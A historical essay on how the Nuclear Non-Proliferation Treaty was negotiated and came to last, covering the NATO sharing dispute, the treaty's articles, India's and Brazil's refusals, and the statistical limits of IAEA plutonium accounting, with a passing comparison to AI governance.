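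The negotiators sent their draft to both governments on 30 September, but neither was fully satisfied. On 10 October Gromyko met Johnson and told reporters that both sides were "striving to reach an agreement", as the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Gromyko, Johnson Talk On A-Spread*. Five days later Rusk assured Johnson that the text would leave existing NATO arrangements alone and would allow a multilateral body as long as it did not own warheads. Johnson reportedly put the chance of the Soviets accepting at less than one in a hundred. In November Gromyko still objected that the American draft did not prohibit transfer to an alliance under joint control, according to a Soviet record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

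Washington and Moscow had agreed by December. Article I bans the transfer of nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or control over them, to any recipient, directly or indirectly, and Article II bans accepting such transfers. "Any recipient" includes an alliance, and the ban on transferring control prevents a country from keeping formal ownership while letting someone else decide when to fire. The table compares the result with the drafts of 1965.

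| Arrangement | American draft | Soviet draft | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving West Germany its own warheads | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A NATO fleet with jointly owned warheads and an American veto | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| American warheads on allied territory, in American custody | Allowed | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| Allied consultation on nuclear plans | Allowed | Unclear | Not mentioned |

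### The American interpretations

The treaty's silence about NATO made West Germany nervous. On 18 January 1967 Foster answered twelve questions from its diplomats. He said the Soviets might not be enthusiastic about some American interpretations but had agreed that whatever the treaty did not prohibit, it permitted. The United States then reduced the twelve questions to four and discussed its answers with all the NATO allies in April:

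- The treaty covered bombs and warheads, but not the aircraft or missiles that carried them.
- It did not deal with allied consultation and planning, so long as nobody transferred weapons or control over them.
- It did not deal with American weapons on allied territory, because no transfer would occur unless there was a decision to go to war, and then the treaty would no longer apply.
- A future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of Britain or France if it controlled its own defence and foreign policy. A looser multilateral body could not receive weapons.

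On 28 April 1967 Foster gave these questions and answers to his Soviet co-chairman in Geneva, Alexei Roshchin, who accepted the paper without comment. Rusk wanted the Soviets to leave the American interpretation unchallenged in public, though he had not expected them to endorse it. An open contradiction would give opponents in Germany and Italy an excuse to reject the treaty. Soviet delegates did not raise NATO's arrangements again in the Geneva negotiations. The United States published the answers in July 1968, during Senate hearings on ratification. Moscow had said it would wait for the outcome of those hearings before ratifying the treaty.

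According to an American briefing paper published by the National Security Archive, the Soviets understood the interpretations but could not be expected to say publicly that NATO's arrangements were acceptable.

Selezneva writes that the Soviet Union continued to think NATO's nuclear sharing violated at least the spirit of the treaty, but kept its criticism quiet. It had large nuclear forces on allied territory, although it never gave its allies access to them. Moscow withdrew those weapons after the Cold War, and since 2014 Russia has said that NATO's practice violates Articles I and II. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, reports that critics still call nuclear sharing covert proliferation.

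Alberque, who headed an arms control section at NATO when he wrote his history, rejects the accusation. The documents largely support him on peacetime, because Moscow had the American answers in writing for more than a year before it signed the treaty. His case is weaker for wartime, when allied crews would receive the warheads. The treaty has no wartime exception, so the American position depends on an interpretation that the Soviets knew about but never endorsed.

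### What each side gave up and why

The United States gave up the Multilateral Force and any other fleet whose warheads would belong to NATO as a whole, and the Soviet Union stopped trying to outlaw nuclear planning and American deployments in NATO. Neither side conceded much, and neither gave up a weapon it already had. Johnson had stopped promoting the fleet almost two years earlier, and Moscow had little chance of getting American weapons out of Europe through this treaty.

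West Germany lost more than either Washington or Moscow, because it would have neither its own nuclear weapons nor a share in NATO's. In return, it received a permanent seat in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group, which the allies announced in December 1966.

The superpowers made this agreement while supporting opposite sides in the Vietnam War, which was the other subject of the dinner on 24 September. They could still agree to ban transfers because, as Gromyko had said two days before the dinner, neither country would gain at the other's expense. Rusk said that they would not have needed a treaty if the matter had concerned only their two countries.

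Both sides were worried about other countries. Rusk was thinking more of Japan, India and Israel than of West Germany, and said that some countries were already "seven months pregnant". Both men had noticed India's position hardening over the past year. Some governments wanted the superpowers to disarm or to guarantee their security before they would sign, and India wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions. Foster warned that other countries were demanding more every day in return for their consent. The superpowers hurried because they expected those demands to keep growing, which is probably the most useful evidence in the negotiations for anyone who wants AI rules set early. But the superpowers already knew that neither wanted to arm anyone else, and Washington and Beijing may not have a similar common interest in AI.

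### Was it collusion?

Political scientists have usually explained the NPT in one of two ways. It was a grand bargain, in which states without the bomb received civilian technology and a promise of disarmament, or it was a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine these explanations in a game-theoretic model, which works out mathematically how each state's best choice depends on what others do. The logic is roughly this:

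1. Most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, so they will go without the bomb if they expect others to do the same.
2. A few states want the bomb regardless and could spoil the arrangement.
3. The superpowers can coerce those few, but could not afford to coerce everyone.
4. They have to do it together, to share the cost and so that neither can exploit the other's restraint.

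Coe and Vaynman think that the superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but that each saw advantages in letting some of its friends have the bomb until well into the 1960s. That view changed because France and China became much more troublesome allies after they acquired nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman support their account with documents from the negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty. They call the cooperation collusion because the superpowers arranged it privately, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other states' expense.

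The records of September 1966 fit that description well. Rusk asked for complete discretion and said he had not told the allies about the talks. He also told Gromyko that an agreed text would leave the two governments much better placed to influence countries they could not force to sign.

The allies were targets of the agreement, but they also influenced it. Selezneva calls the outcome a double compromise, because the American position was itself a compromise with allies before Moscow negotiated over it. The United States consulted NATO on the draft and gave West Germany a role in planning. Polish and East German pressure had also helped harden the Soviet position. Coe and Vaynman's model better explains why the superpowers needed each other than why the text is worded so carefully on NATO.

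In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of scholarly reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but disputes the reason. He thinks they changed course because the Soviet Union was becoming able to devastate the United States and the crises over Berlin and Cuba had shown how easily a war could start, which made sharing weapons with allies too risky. He also thinks Moscow worried far more about Germany than about China all along. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai that quotes a Soviet diplomat at the UN saying that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India when it tested a nuclear device in 1974.

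Nuti seems right about Soviet priorities. Gromyko repeatedly asked about shared forces and German access, and Moscow did not object to India's test, as it would have if its main aim had been to stop every new nuclear state. Fear of war does less to explain why the agreement took until 1966. Within a year of the Cuban crisis, Rusk had spoken of a common interest and Khrushchev had told his allies he could accept NATO's existing arrangements. The dispute over the fleet delayed agreement for another three years, largely because Washington did not want to abandon the plan without offering West Germany something in its place.

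## 1965–1968: What states without the bomb asked for and got

While Washington and Moscow argued about NATO, the countries that would have to go without the bomb were setting terms of their own. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 2028 by 93 votes to none, with five abstentions. Its five principles came from the eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and Egypt. A treaty should:

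- leave no loopholes through which nuclear weapons could spread;
- contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers;
- be a step towards disarmament, particularly nuclear disarmament;
- have acceptable and workable provisions to make it effective;
- leave states free to set up regional zones without nuclear weapons.

The resolution was not binding and did not define a balance. But no government had voted against it, so critics could hold the superpowers to it.

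The first joint American and Soviet draft, dated 24 August 1967, did little to meet the second and third principles. It mentioned disarmament and help with peaceful explosions only in the preamble, as statements of intention. The treaty would last forever. Article III, on inspections, consisted of the heading "International Control" and a blank space.

The draft also set a cut-off date of 1 January 1967 for counting as a nuclear-weapon state, which included China but not India. The U.S. Department of State's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) explained that the aim was to stop the number of such states from growing. The draft used that date because in late 1966 the General Assembly had asked all countries to do nothing that might spread nuclear weapons before a treaty was ready. The date had already passed when the draft appeared, so no country could gain nuclear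 status by hurrying to test.

### Article III: the quarrel over inspectors

Inspectors had little chance of catching a secret transfer of weapons or designs, so the negotiators concentrated on checking that states without the bomb were not making one. George Bunn, an American negotiator, calls these checks the biggest issue still open in 1966. *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006) attributes the difficulty to two agencies both claiming the job.

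Euratom, the nuclear agency of Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany, had its own inspectors. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors as well, partly because some of them might be Soviet citizens. The Soviet Union suspected that NATO allies inspecting one another would be lenient, and wanted the IAEA to inspect every Euratom country except France, which counted as a nuclear-weapon state. Euratom also legally owned the civilian fissile material in its member countries, so their governments could not simply sign it over to another inspectorate.

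The first American draft, in 1965, asked parties only to help apply IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards". Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US disarmament agency, then suggested that the IAEA check the work of Euratom's inspectors, much as an auditor checks a company's books. West Germany and Italy were not persuaded, so the next American draft, in 1966, left inspections out.

Bunn and the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev, who had got to know each other on walks in the mountains near Geneva, later helped turn the audit idea into treaty language. Timerbaev proposed that countries could accept safeguards "either individually or together with other States", which covered Euratom without naming it. Neither delegation had permission to offer anything new, so they agreed that the Americans would report the text to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets would report it to Moscow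 as an American one. Foster, the head of the American delegation, privately told Rusk what had happened. The disarmament agency's internal history, declassified by the U.S. Department of State (2018), calls what is probably this text a Soviet compromise of 1 September 1967.

West Germany and Italy still objected, and on 2 November the United States offered a version that took account of Euratom's demands. The Soviet Union accepted it in January 1968, once the United States agreed to say publicly that any deal with Euratom must enable the IAEA to give assurance that nobody was diverting material. American officials thought the Soviets had realised that delay put the treaty at risk. States without nuclear weapons had arranged their own conference for August, where they could organise their demands.

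The final Article III sets deadlines for each non-nuclear-weapon state to start negotiating a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and to bring it into force. The United States confirmed in March 1968 that the article does not cover fuel for nuclear-powered warships, because this is not a peaceful use.

Several countries wanted the same inspections for everyone. Japan worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its companies but not from their competitors. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors even to its civilian plants, and American officials told Romania that insisting on such inspections would mean no treaty. The United States and Britain voluntarily offered to open their own civilian plants, which led Canada to reconsider its objections.

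Euratom's members also kept some bargaining power after the text was final by delaying ratification until the IAEA had worked out detailed inspection rules they could accept, which it did in the early 1970s.

### Article IV: access to nuclear technology

Mexico did more than any other country to move promises from the preamble into the treaty's articles. On 19 September 1967 its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed amendments that became the basis of Articles IV to VII. Article VII protects the right to make regional treaties. Mexico cared about it because Latin American countries had just concluded the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from their region.

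The August draft already recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a right to share in information about it. Castañeda also wanted countries to have a duty to help others if they could. He argued that states without the bomb were giving up certain activities for all time, so they were entitled to any civilian benefits of those activities. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967) shows that he expected little from this duty. He called it "imperfect and general" and said its practical value would depend on the will of the nuclear powers.

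Under the final article, parties able to help "shall" cooperate in developing nuclear energy, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states. The article also covers the exchange of equipment and materials, which was not in the August draft. But nobody can use it to demand a particular reactor, quantity or price. Fisher told Australian diplomats in May 1968 that the United States could not in good conscience promise any and all help, and that he was not sure it would share gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium.

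The right to develop nuclear energy probably mattered more to the industrial countries than the promise of help. West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, thought this right included enriching uranium and separating plutonium. Bunn says that Washington could not deny the Germans either one if it wanted them to join the treaty.

Australia wanted to know exactly when peaceful work would become the "manufacture" of a weapon, which Article II prohibits. Its prime minister, John Gorton, was reluctant to give up the nuclear option for 25 years, and American visitors found that its nuclear officials were confident they could build a bomb at short notice. In a note of 11 May 1968 the United States said that:

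- enriching uranium and stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme were allowed under safeguards;
- building a prototype bomb, or parts that could only be useful in one, was prohibited;
- evidence that an activity was meant to produce a bomb would count against a state, even if the activity was under safeguards.

Later that month, the political scientist Richard Rosecrance warned in a study for the State Department that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", the point at which it needed little time to assemble a bomb, and then leave the treaty. The National Security Archive published the study in *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Rosecrance thought the best protection was for the United States to keep its forces and political commitments overseas, so that its allies felt no need for a bomb. The negotiators had little choice but to leave the loophole, because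 a ban on enrichment would have driven away several of the countries the treaty was meant to bind.

### Article V: peaceful explosions

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers were experimenting with nuclear explosions for civilian projects such as digging canals. Brazil and India wanted to be free to develop their own explosives for this purpose. Both superpowers refused because nobody could tell such a device from a bomb. Rusk told Brazil's foreign minister that an explosive able to move a mountain could also remove a city.

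Castañeda accepted the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, but said that countries that gave them up must have a right to their benefits. Article V therefore requires nuclear-weapon states to share the benefits without discrimination and to charge as little as possible for the explosives, excluding research costs. In May 1968 Latin American countries also secured a promise that states could obtain these benefits through an international body in which non-nuclear-weapon states were adequately represented. In *Report of the Representative of Mexico*, the Mexican delegate García Robles (1968) called this perhaps the most important of the late changes and expected the benefits to be of incalculable importance very soon.

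Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had told the Brazilians only weeks earlier that his country had spent billions of dollars without developing a satisfactory device. The United States eventually abandoned the idea. Article V, one of the most detailed promises the nuclear powers made, turned out to be worth very little.

### Article VI: the duty to negotiate

The August draft declared an intention to end the nuclear arms race as soon as possible. The non-aligned countries had suggested such a declaration in 1966, but Mexico now wanted a limited legal duty. Castañeda admitted that demanding specific disarmament measures would amount to opposing the treaty. He said the nuclear powers could promise only to try to reach agreement with one another.

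His draft obliged each nuclear-weapon state "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending all nuclear tests, stopping the manufacture of weapons, and eliminating existing weapons and the means of delivering them. He also called this an imperfect obligation, because it carried no penalties, but thought it would have political weight.

The superpowers kept the duty but removed the list because they could not agree on what it should include. The Americans gave this explanation to Romania, which had asked for firmer commitments. Brazil and India also asked for specific measures, without success. In February 1968, Sweden won a more modest amendment that added an explicit mention of nuclear disarmament and called for an end to the arms race "at an early date". Mexico tried again in May to include a halt to making and improving weapons, but State Department officials objected that checking this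 would mean "standing guard over every weapon".

The Italian foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had proposed a much stronger link between disarmament and nonproliferation. Under his plan, the promise to go without the bomb would lapse if the nuclear powers failed to make progress on disarmament and on protecting other states from nuclear attack. Fisher considered the plan a competitor to the treaty and thought Italy was looking for a way to drop it. Under the actual treaty, states without the bomb must keep their promise unless they withdraw, even if the nuclear powers don't disarm.

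Article VI applies to every party, including those without nuclear weapons. It names no specific measures, and governments have argued ever since about how much it requires.

### Articles VIII and X: reviews, duration and withdrawal

The August draft provided for one review conference after five years. West Germany, Italy, Spain and Romania wanted one automatically every five years. The United States proposed to hold more if a majority of parties asked for them. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, thought this would lead to unnecessary conferences, though he might accept it if the nuclear powers could veto each one. The American diplomat Samuel De Palma replied that a veto would look like giving with one hand and taking away with the other.

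In March 1968 Moscow agreed that a majority of the treaty's parties could request a review conference every five years, which Sweden had also proposed. Britain persuaded the superpowers to let the conferences examine the aims in the preamble, including disarmament. But Article VIII gives the conferences no power to order a state to do anything.

Washington had wanted a permanent treaty, but Italy and West Germany wanted a time limit. The compromise was an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods. The Americans also wanted each party to have an explicit right to leave when that decision was made. The Soviets removed that right, so a state that disliked the majority's decision in 1995 would have had to use the ordinary withdrawal clause.

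Even 25 years seemed long to some governments. Brazilian officials complained of a technological freeze. West Germany feared being bound by the treaty after NATO dissolved, since members could leave the alliance from 1969. American officials replied that a fundamental change in NATO's guarantee would justify withdrawal from the treaty, and Johnson publicly reaffirmed the American commitment when the treaty opened for signature.

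Article X requires three months' notice of withdrawal and, unlike the Partial Test Ban Treaty, obliges a departing state to inform the Security Council and give its reasons. The superpowers kept the reporting requirement over objections from Brazil and Romania, but each state still decides for itself whether events have endangered its supreme interests. The Council may discuss the state's reasons, but the article gives it no power to reject them.

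Italy also proposed that the treaty take effect only after 80 ratifications, including those of the ten countries with the most nuclear power capacity, which might have killed it. American officials calculated that such a rule would give a veto to West Germany, India, Japan, Israel and South Africa, among others. They kept the threshold at 40 states besides the nuclear powers and included no requirement based on technical ability, so the treaty could take effect without the countries most able to build a bomb.

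### Resolution 255: protection from nuclear attack

Non-aligned countries wanted nuclear powers to promise never to attack them with nuclear weapons, and to help them if anyone else did. The United States refused to put either promise in the treaty, arguing that the subject was too complex and too many interests were at stake.

The superpowers discussed a separate promise not to use nuclear weapons, but each wanted an exception for the other's allies. Soviet premier Kosygin proposed to protect only countries with no nuclear weapons on their territory, which would have excluded West Germany. The United States proposed to protect any non-nuclear party not taking part in an attack assisted by a nuclear power. Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov told Bunn in February 1968 that the Soviet military would not accept the American version while American weapons were in West Germany. The superpowers dropped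 the idea, and the Joint Chiefs opposed reviving it in April because it might lead to further limits on American nuclear options.

The remaining option was a promise to help states attacked with nuclear weapons. *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (Burns, 1969) notes that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain read out declarations at the Security Council on 17 June 1968, and that the Council adopted Resolution 255 two days later. The resolution recognises that the Council, especially its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately if a state without nuclear weapons suffered a nuclear attack or was threatened with one. It also welcomes the intention of certain states to assist a victim that belongs to the treaty.

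The promise was deliberately vague. A British diplomat asked Foster whether the wording was meant to suggest possible military action without creating a commitment, and Foster said yes. Any permanent member could also veto action by the Council. Sweden's delegate remarked that a great effort had produced very little.

Latin America got a firmer promise through a separate treaty. A protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco commits nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. The United States signed the protocol in April 1968, but the Soviet Union did not sign until the late 1970s.

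### India's case for refusing

India had helped to write the principles in Resolution 2028, and told the General Assembly in 1968 that the treaty did not meet them. IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study from an Indian defence research institute, sets out its public objections:

- The treaty stopped new countries from getting the bomb but did not stop the nuclear powers from building more.
- Only states without the bomb had to accept inspections.
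- Only the nuclear powers could develop peaceful explosives. India's delegate, M.A. Husain, had dismissed their offer to provide the service as "atomic apartheid".
- The duty to disarm had no time limit and was an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it".

India's greatest worry was China, which had defeated it in a border war two years before testing its first bomb. The treaty allowed China to keep building weapons, whether or not it joined, while India would have to give up the option of building them. In April 1967 the Indian government sent an envoy, L.K. Jha, to Moscow, Washington and London to ask about guarantees. By November an Indian diplomat at the UN was saying that events in Vietnam and the Middle East had shown that such guarantees were meaningless.

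In December 1967, Canada's high commissioner warned India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, that refusing to sign the treaty might lead the Canadian parliament to review its aid to India and nuclear cooperation. She told him that, with China and Pakistan as neighbours, she saw no alternative to keeping open the option of making nuclear weapons. The United States told India that absolute security against China was impossible, even with an Indian bomb, and that disarmament and international cooperation offered a better chance. It did not offer India a security guarantee of its own.

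Vikram Sarabhai, who ran India's atomic energy commission and opposed building nuclear explosives, told an American official in April 1968 that he would change his mind about the treaty in return for a freeze on the superpowers' nuclear forces, security guarantees that also covered nuclear threats, and the same rule on peaceful nuclear explosives for every country. The nuclear powers would not go that far.

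Indian officials were franker in government papers from the same month, which IDSA quotes, than in the speeches. Husain wrote that the line between peaceful and military explosives was "scientifically untenable", and that it would be hard to justify putting disarmament measures in a treaty about the spread of weapons. He still advised repeating the complaint about existing arsenals to justify India's decision. He also advised against overemphasizing China, since the nuclear powers might respond by offering more assurances and the Indian public might demand a bomb. A committee of senior officials recommended voting for any improvements to the disarmament provisions and then saying they did not go far enough.

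IDSA concludes that India used idealistic arguments to disguise its national interest and had decided to refuse the treaty before the joint draft of March 1968. The papers support the first point, although India's objections about inspections and deadlines were accurate whatever its motives. The timing is less certain. Gandhi seems to have decided in 1967, but a cabinet committee met on 29 March without reaching a decision and did not choose refusal until 18 April. In either case, better wording would probably not have persuaded India to sign, because a state that wants to keep the option of building a bomb cannot accept Article II.

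American officials had already concluded that they should not delay the treaty for India. Going ahead without India also meant going ahead without Pakistan, which would not sign unless India did.

### Brazil and peaceful explosives

Brazil's main demand was the right to make peaceful nuclear explosives, which it said the Treaty of Tlatelolco allowed. Mexico and the United States read that treaty differently. Brazil also complained that the superpowers had made no real commitment to disarm and that China would be outside the treaty.

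For a time Brazil was a more active opponent than India. In April 1968 it sent other UN members a memorandum against the treaty, and its foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, said publicly that he would try to impede it. On 6 May he told US Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Brazil would not campaign against the treaty or propose amendments, but that he did not want people at home to accuse him of dropping Brazil's demands. Rusk expected Argentina and Chile to delay if Brazil did, and none of the three joined until the 1990s.

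### The General Assembly vote of June 1968

American officials wanted the General Assembly to approve the treaty before the August conference and before the US election campaign took up the Senate's time. Their plan, described in a cable of 5 April, was to isolate countries close to having the bomb, such as India, from the large majority with no prospect of building one. In mid-April they counted 22 governments in favour and 26 probably in favour, with many African and Latin American countries undecided.

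Mexico used this uncertainty to reopen the text. García Robles told both superpowers at the outset that Mexico would vote for the treaty even if they changed nothing, but that improvements would win it wider support. He drafted a short list of changes that left the treaty's structure alone, and the Latin American group approved the list with two additions from Chile. On 31 May the superpowers issued a revised treaty with two of the six proposals almost word for word and parts of three others. García Robles thought the changes gained the treaty at least twenty votes.

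On 12 June the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including India, Brazil, Argentina and France. Many of the countries that voted in favour were less committed than the count suggests. Pakistan, Sweden, Indonesia and Chile said they were not promising to sign, and Israel voted in favour but never joined. A country that could not build a bomb had little to lose by approving the treaty, and even one that could was still free not to join after voting for it.

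The table shows what became of the main demands. "Binding" means the result is a legal duty, and "checkable" means other countries can find out whether a state is carrying it out. The most intrusive checks apply to states without the bomb. The nuclear powers' promises on technology and disarmament are binding but too loosely worded to check in the same way.

| Demand | Result | Binding? | Checkable? |
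|---|---|---|---|
| A role for Euratom's inspectors | Joint agreements with the IAEA, which checks Euratom's work | Yes | Yes |
| Inspections in nuclear-weapon states | Voluntary American and British offers | Not under the treaty | Only where the state admits inspectors |
| Help with peaceful nuclear energy | A duty to cooperate, with no set amount | Yes | Hardly |
| The right to make peaceful explosives | Refused, with a promise of cheap access to the benefits | Yes, for the promise | Largely untested, as the technology came to little |
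| Specific disarmament measures | A duty to negotiate in good faith | Yes | Talks are visible, but good faith is open to dispute |
| Regular reviews | A conference every five years if a majority wants one | Yes | Yes |
| A limited term | 25 years, then a majority decision | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom to leave | Three months' notice, with reasons | Yes | The notice is, but each state judges its own reasons |
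| Help against nuclear attack | Resolution 255 and three declarations of intention | No specific duty to help | Only after an attack or threat |
| A promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them | Left out of the treaty and Resolution 255 | No | No |

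## 1968–1995: How inspections, export controls and permanent extension made the treaty last

The treaty came into force on 5 March 1970 with large gaps in its membership. France and China, two of the five nuclear-weapon states, stayed out. So did India, Pakistan, Israel, South Africa, Brazil and Argentina. West Germany and Japan had signed but not ratified, so the treaty did not yet bind them. By the spring of 1995 it had 178 parties, including all of these countries except India, Pakistan, Israel and Brazil.

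Every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty could veto amendments, so governments left the text unchanged and addressed its weaknesses through inspection agreements, export rules and the decisions of a 1995 conference.

### West Germany and Japan

West Germany nearly delayed the treaty from taking effect. *West Germany's Signature of the NPT* (Goroku, 2018) explains that the Soviet Union would not ratify until West Germany had signed, and the United States wanted to ratify together with the Soviet Union. Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger's coalition could not agree on whether to sign. Some conservatives feared that the treaty would leave the country "defenseless" against the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Archive, although the United States kept so many nuclear weapons there that the US ambassador called West Germany the world's third largest nuclear country.

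Willy Brandt became chancellor after the September 1969 election, and his government signed the treaty on 28 November. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes the signature as a first step in his policy of improving relations with the East, which led to a treaty with Moscow in 1970 and a seat at the UN in 1973. Brandt's government attached conditions, and the US Embassy in Bonn reported in a 1969 telegram that ratification would depend on talks between Euratom and the IAEA about inspections. The two agencies signed an agreement in 1973, and West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975.

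Japan signed the treaty in 1970 but took six more years to ratify it. NTI's *Sixty Years After Nuclear Devastation* attributes the delay to strong opposition to the treaty's unequal terms and a limited debate about whether Japan might one day want its own bomb. Tokyo also wanted inspections no stricter than Euratom's. By August 1974, Japanese officials could point to an agreement in principle with the IAEA on equal treatment, normal relations with China, and an American alliance as firm as before. When Japan's parliament approved the treaty, President Ford called the approval a "singularly important event in the life of the treaty" (*Statement on the Japanese Diet's Approval for Ratification of the Treaty*, 1976).

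In 1977, the United States turned its offer to open civilian plants to inspection into a formal agreement with the IAEA. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, traces that agreement to complaints about unequal inspections that Japan and the Europeans raised in 1967.

West Germany and Japan could have built a bomb sooner than almost any other country outside the treaty, so the superpowers highly valued their membership. Before ratifying, the two countries helped shape an inspection system that industrial countries could accept, but that system had serious weaknesses.

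### The standard safeguards agreement

Older safeguards agreements covered only specified facilities or materials, according to an IAEA comparison of safeguards systems. A country could buy one reactor under inspection and build another without inspection. In 2024 the IAEA still had agreements of this kind with India, Israel and Pakistan, and voluntary agreements covering selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

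The NPT needed something broader. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model that non-nuclear-weapon states have followed since. It covers all the nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful activities, and works roughly like this:

1. The government gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and design information for each plant that handles it.
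2. The government and the agency divide the plants into "material balance areas", where operators can measure everything that enters, leaves or remains.
3. Operators keep records, and the government reports every change within 30 days of the end of the month.
4. Inspectors compare the reports with the records, take their own measurements and samples, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits.
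5. For each area, the agency states how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

The stated objective of inspections is to detect any diversion of material from peaceful use in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Inspectors have no power to stop a government from taking its own uranium. If the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, its governing board can report the matter to the UN Security Council.

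Much of the document protects the country under inspection. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must guard commercial secrets, whose exposure had worried Japan. A government can turn down individual inspectors. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance. They usually give between a day and a week's notice, although they can make some visits unannounced. Uranium mines are exempt.

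The agency can also request a "special inspection" if it thinks a government's information is inadequate. It must first consult that government and get its agreement to visit additional places, though in an urgent case the board can call on the government to act without delay. For twenty years, the IAEA did not use this power to look for secret plants. Routine inspections checked whether a country's declaration was correct but did very little to establish whether it was complete.

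### Significant quantities and detection times

Inspectors have to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA's threshold is the "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, which allows for losses during manufacture.

Inspectors also have to know how quickly they must notice a loss, which depends on how long a government would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb if it had already built and tested everything else. The table lists the glossary's figures alongside the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 edition.

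| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
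| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Even a perfect inspection system might not detect the loss of separated plutonium until the material had been made into bomb parts. Inspectors aim to notice such a loss within a month, but a government with plutonium metal and a finished design might have the parts within ten days.

### A worked example: 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year

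At most reactors inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, and none should be missing. Reprocessing plants are much harder. They dissolve used fuel in acid and move the plutonium through tanks and pipes as liquid and then powder, so operators must measure it, and every measurement has some error. The calculation itself is simple bookkeeping:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

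Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. It should have 600 left. If the operators find only 560, 40 kilograms are unaccounted for, or five significant quantities.

That shortfall could be measurement error. The IAEA's international standard for a plutonium reprocessing plant is a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent of the plutonium that passes through it. One percent of 8,000 kilograms is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so a plant that diverted nothing could easily come out 40 kilograms short.

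The uncertainty of 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, which makes it possible to work out how much a government could take. Inspectors do not want to accuse honest operators too often. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, they would have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kilograms. If errors follow the usual bell curve and inspectors have only one annual balance to go on, the chances of an alarm are as follows:

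| Plutonium taken during the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 percent |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6 percent |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26 percent |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95 percent |

Taking one bomb's worth of plutonium would hardly change the odds that inspectors detect a loss. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that a diversion at Rokkasho, a reprocessing plant planned in Japan, would have to reach 246 kilograms before inspectors could be 95 percent sure of it (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

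More inspectors would not solve this. The standard agreement already allows about 2,700 inspector-days a year at a plant that size. Taking stock more often should help, because a monthly balance would cover only 667 kilograms, and 1 percent of that is less than one significant quantity. But an instrument that reads slightly low in January will probably read low in February too, so the errors add up. Plutonium also sticks to equipment and collects in scrap and waste, where it is hard to measure.

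Lyman collects several cases in which these problems arose:

- At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994. The operator blamed powder stuck in the equipment. It spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and two years later it had reduced the figure to less than 10.
- At the Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan admitted in 2003 that measurements since 1977 had fallen 206 kilograms short of estimates. It later explained all but 59, mostly as plutonium lost in waste.
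- At Sellafield in Britain, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium for months before anyone noticed in 2005. The plant had advertised an accounting system that worked in nearly real time.

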